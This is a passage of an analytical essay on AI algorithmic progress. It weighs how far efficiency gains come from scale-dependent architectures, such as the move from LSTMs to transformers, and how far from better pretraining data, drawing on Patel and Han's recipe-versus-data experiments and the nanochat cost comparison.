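Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary dense transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a LessWrong post that draws on their work, goes further and treats the published halving time of 8 months as mostly an artefact of this kind.

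If the extrapolation holds, a developer who had kept using LSTMs would have needed thousands of times more compute in 2023, so calling the gain an artefact is too strong. But the measured rate of efficiency improvement is a poor guide to the future, because it would fall if budgets stopped growing, even with the same number of researchers producing the same number of ideas. Using the first version's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold with budgets growing as they did, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that improvement came from the switch to transformers.

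Scale-dependence does little to explain fast catch-up progress. A developer who matches an existing model with less compute has a smaller budget, where gains that grow with compute are smaller. Scher found that the compute needed for a given score fell by a median of 16× a year between 2023 and 2025, but this was after the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so that switch can't explain the fall. Most of it must have another cause, and if that isn't measurement error, better data is the obvious candidate.

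### Better data as the missing factor

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments can't measure gains from better data. Estimates based on published models include those gains. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that those gains make up most of what is usually called algorithmic progress.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one open training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is a far larger collection of web text, filtered by a program trained to pick out text that improves a model. Patel and Han trained combinations of recipe and text at five budgets from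 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and found the best model size for each combination at each budget.

Losses on different text collections can't be compared, so the models were scored on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 text gave a 12.0× gain over the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7× gain over the 2019 recipe.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a text effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. In terms of compute, however, the gains overlap a great deal. If they were independent, the 2025 recipe and text together should give about 44×, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. A developer who already had the 2025 text would thus gain only about 25 per cent more from the newer recipe, while one who already had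 the recipe would gain a further factor of 4 from the text. The text contributes more in either order, but its exact share depends on which improvement we count first.

The test also favours curated text. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, and Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English prose. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a benchmark of programming problems. Filtering for text that raises scores can be a mild form of training on the test task.

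It is also unclear whether a 12-fold gain would persist at larger budgets. Patel and Han point out that poor text harms a small model more than a large one, because the small model has less capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. Most of the web collections that Gundlach and colleagues consider were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, although one newer collection reportedly gave a 10-fold gain. Gains from data may therefore shrink with scale while gains from architecture grow. If so, an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would exaggerate the importance of data at the frontier.

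Training nanochat, a small open model, to GPT-2's level on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The LessWrong post divides this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from running the chips more efficiently, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, together by 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. That rate is close to Patel and Han's 1.57×, but this is a rough check because the split is the author's guess, chosen to be plausible.

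Both rates are well below the usual estimate of 3× a year. Over six years, 3× a year compounds to 729×, about 50 times as much as Patel and Han measured. They attribute the shortfall partly to gains that appear only at larger scale or with longer contexts, and partly to their choice of benchmark. They also left out synthetic data, expert-written text and new text sources, which companies now spend heavily on.

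The better explanation depends on the estimate. The 22,000-fold figure is based on loss on fixed passages of Wikipedia and news text, and the LessWrong post's author doubts that better training data helps much with that kind of measure. The period it covers also includes the move from LSTMs to transformers, so scale-dependence is the more natural explanation. The index-based rates since 2023 compare transformers with each other on questions that developers prepare for, so better data and post-training are more likely explanations. Epoch AI adds that capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent designs do. But some of the studies that find fast progress exclude every model known to be distilled, so their figures should already leave out the largest data-related savings.

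None of these experiments tested post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to be scale-dependent, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before a developer can reward its successes, and small models succeed too rarely. Nobody has published a curve of reinforcement learning's gain against compute.
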